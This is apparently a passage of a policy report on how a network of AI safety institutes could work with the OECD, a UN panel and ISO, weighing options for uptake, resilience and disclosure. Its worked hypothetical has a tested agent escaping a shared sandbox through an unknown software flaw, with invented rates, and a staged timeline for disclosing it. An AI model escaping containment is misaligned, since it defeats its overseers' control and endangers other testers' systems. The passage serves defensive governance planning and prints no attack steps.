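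**Uptake.** Other bodies can't adopt work that the members keep to themselves. They may adopt published guidance if they notice it and find it useful, though there are few signs of this so far. Advisers and lead members have a better chance of getting the Network's work adopted because they can suggest wording before a text is final. A hosted secretariat would make the Network more familiar to the host's member governments, but the G7 was familiar with GPAI and still chose another body to monitor the Hiroshima code. A merged body could publish with more authority, but if the United States stayed out, the developers of most leading models might ignore it.

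**Resilience.** A separate Network has no outside commitments to break, but nothing holds its members together if one loses interest. Published methods remain available whatever a government does later. An adviser who represents all ten members may have to stay silent if one objects, although institutes could still advise in their own names. Relying on lead members is the most fragile arrangement, because a single change of government could remove the Network's only contact with a body, though a deputy from another country would help. A hosted secretariat keeps its staff and records when a member withdraws. A merged organisation would also survive a withdrawal, but it would lose the departing country's testers and perhaps access to its developers' models.

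The dispute over British access to American models shows that resilience has limits. A British minister had to lobby to get the American policy reversed, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. None of the six options would have prevented the American request, but a hosted secretariat or a published method would have let the other members continue their joint work.

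Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because governments will weigh them differently. The British institute could lose its purpose if developers stopped trusting it, while a country with no institute may care far more about legitimacy and access to useful methods. Combining options also reduces some weaknesses. For instance, if members publish a method first, an adviser can bring an agreed text to the meeting and needs less time to consult other members.

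### A worked case: an agent that escapes

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement with its developer. It runs the model as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that many other testers also use. In 12 of 40 runs (invented figures), the agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox software and escapes. No earlier model had done this in the same test.

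The observed rate is 30%, but with only 40 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Even 18% would be alarming, so the institute can issue a warning without a more precise figure, but it needs one before telling a standards committee how common the problem is.

The institute could share the steps of the attack, the model's name and score, the general fact that an agent can now escape, or its testing method. These carry very different risks. In 2024 Adan and colleagues judged testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of incidents safe to share among institutes. They expected institutes to be more reluctant to share techniques for bringing out a model's abilities or details of its design. Results that affect national security might go only to countries that already share intelligence.

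| When | Who learns of it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The developer, the maker of the sandbox and the national cybersecurity agency | The full finding, including the steps of the attack |
| Within two days | The other nine institutes | A warning not to run capable agents in this sandbox |
| Within two weeks | One or two institutes with secure systems, if the developer agrees | Enough detail to repeat the test |
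| After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest | The public, including the OECD and the UN panel | What happened, how often and under what conditions, without the steps of the attack |
| After about six months | A standards committee | A proposed requirement for testing containment, with results from at least two institutes |

The other institutes need the warning quickly because their own tests may be unsafe. The developer should have no veto over it, since the flaw is in someone else's software and the warning need not name the model. The 90-day limit follows a common practice among security researchers, who give a software maker a fixed time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The institute might extend the limit if publication would put hospitals or power stations at risk.

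The OECD would probably classify the escape as a hazard, or as an incident if the agent had damaged an outside system. The UN panel needs a public account that its members can cite and compare with other evidence. The standards committee can wait longest, because a requirement based on one model and one sandbox might be out of date before ISO published it.

If the Network stayed separate, the first three steps could go ahead as planned, but the institutes would publish nothing jointly. The OECD and the UN panel would have to rely on press reports, if there were any. A testing team in Brazil that used the same sandbox might hear nothing until the sandbox's maker released a fix.

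Under the publishing option, the members would release a single public account after the repair. This is quick and treats all countries equally, but nobody would be responsible for getting the account to the people who need it. For example, the experts drafting ISO's document on red teaming might not see it in time to change their text.

An adviser in that working group could explain why testers should check the sandbox as well as the agent. The Network would need to secure its place there beforehand, since it could not win a vote of national standards bodies during an emergency. Advisers to the UN panel, whether through the link that Finlay proposed or a simpler exchange of papers, could also correct the common misreading that an agent escaping in 30% of these tests would also escape from 30% of all computer systems.

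Each lead member would receive a cleared summary and pass it to the body it is responsible for. The institute that made the discovery would not have to deal with four organisations while still investigating. But if the developer was American and the lead member for the OECD was the American institute, the US government might ask that institute to delay. The mandate should therefore let the discovering institute send the cleared summary directly once an agreed deadline has passed.

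A hosted secretariat could help most with the warning in the first two days. Its staff could keep a current list of contacts in all ten institutes and confirm that each had received the message. They could do this without knowing the steps of the attack. The host's member governments might ask for more details, so the contract would have to bar the secretariat in advance from providing them.

After a merger, the institute's duty to inform dozens of governments could conflict with its promise to the developer. The merged body could share the details with only a few governments that have secure systems, but those governments would then form a group much like the Network within it. The developer might also have refused to share the model, and then nobody outside the company would have learned of the escape before release.
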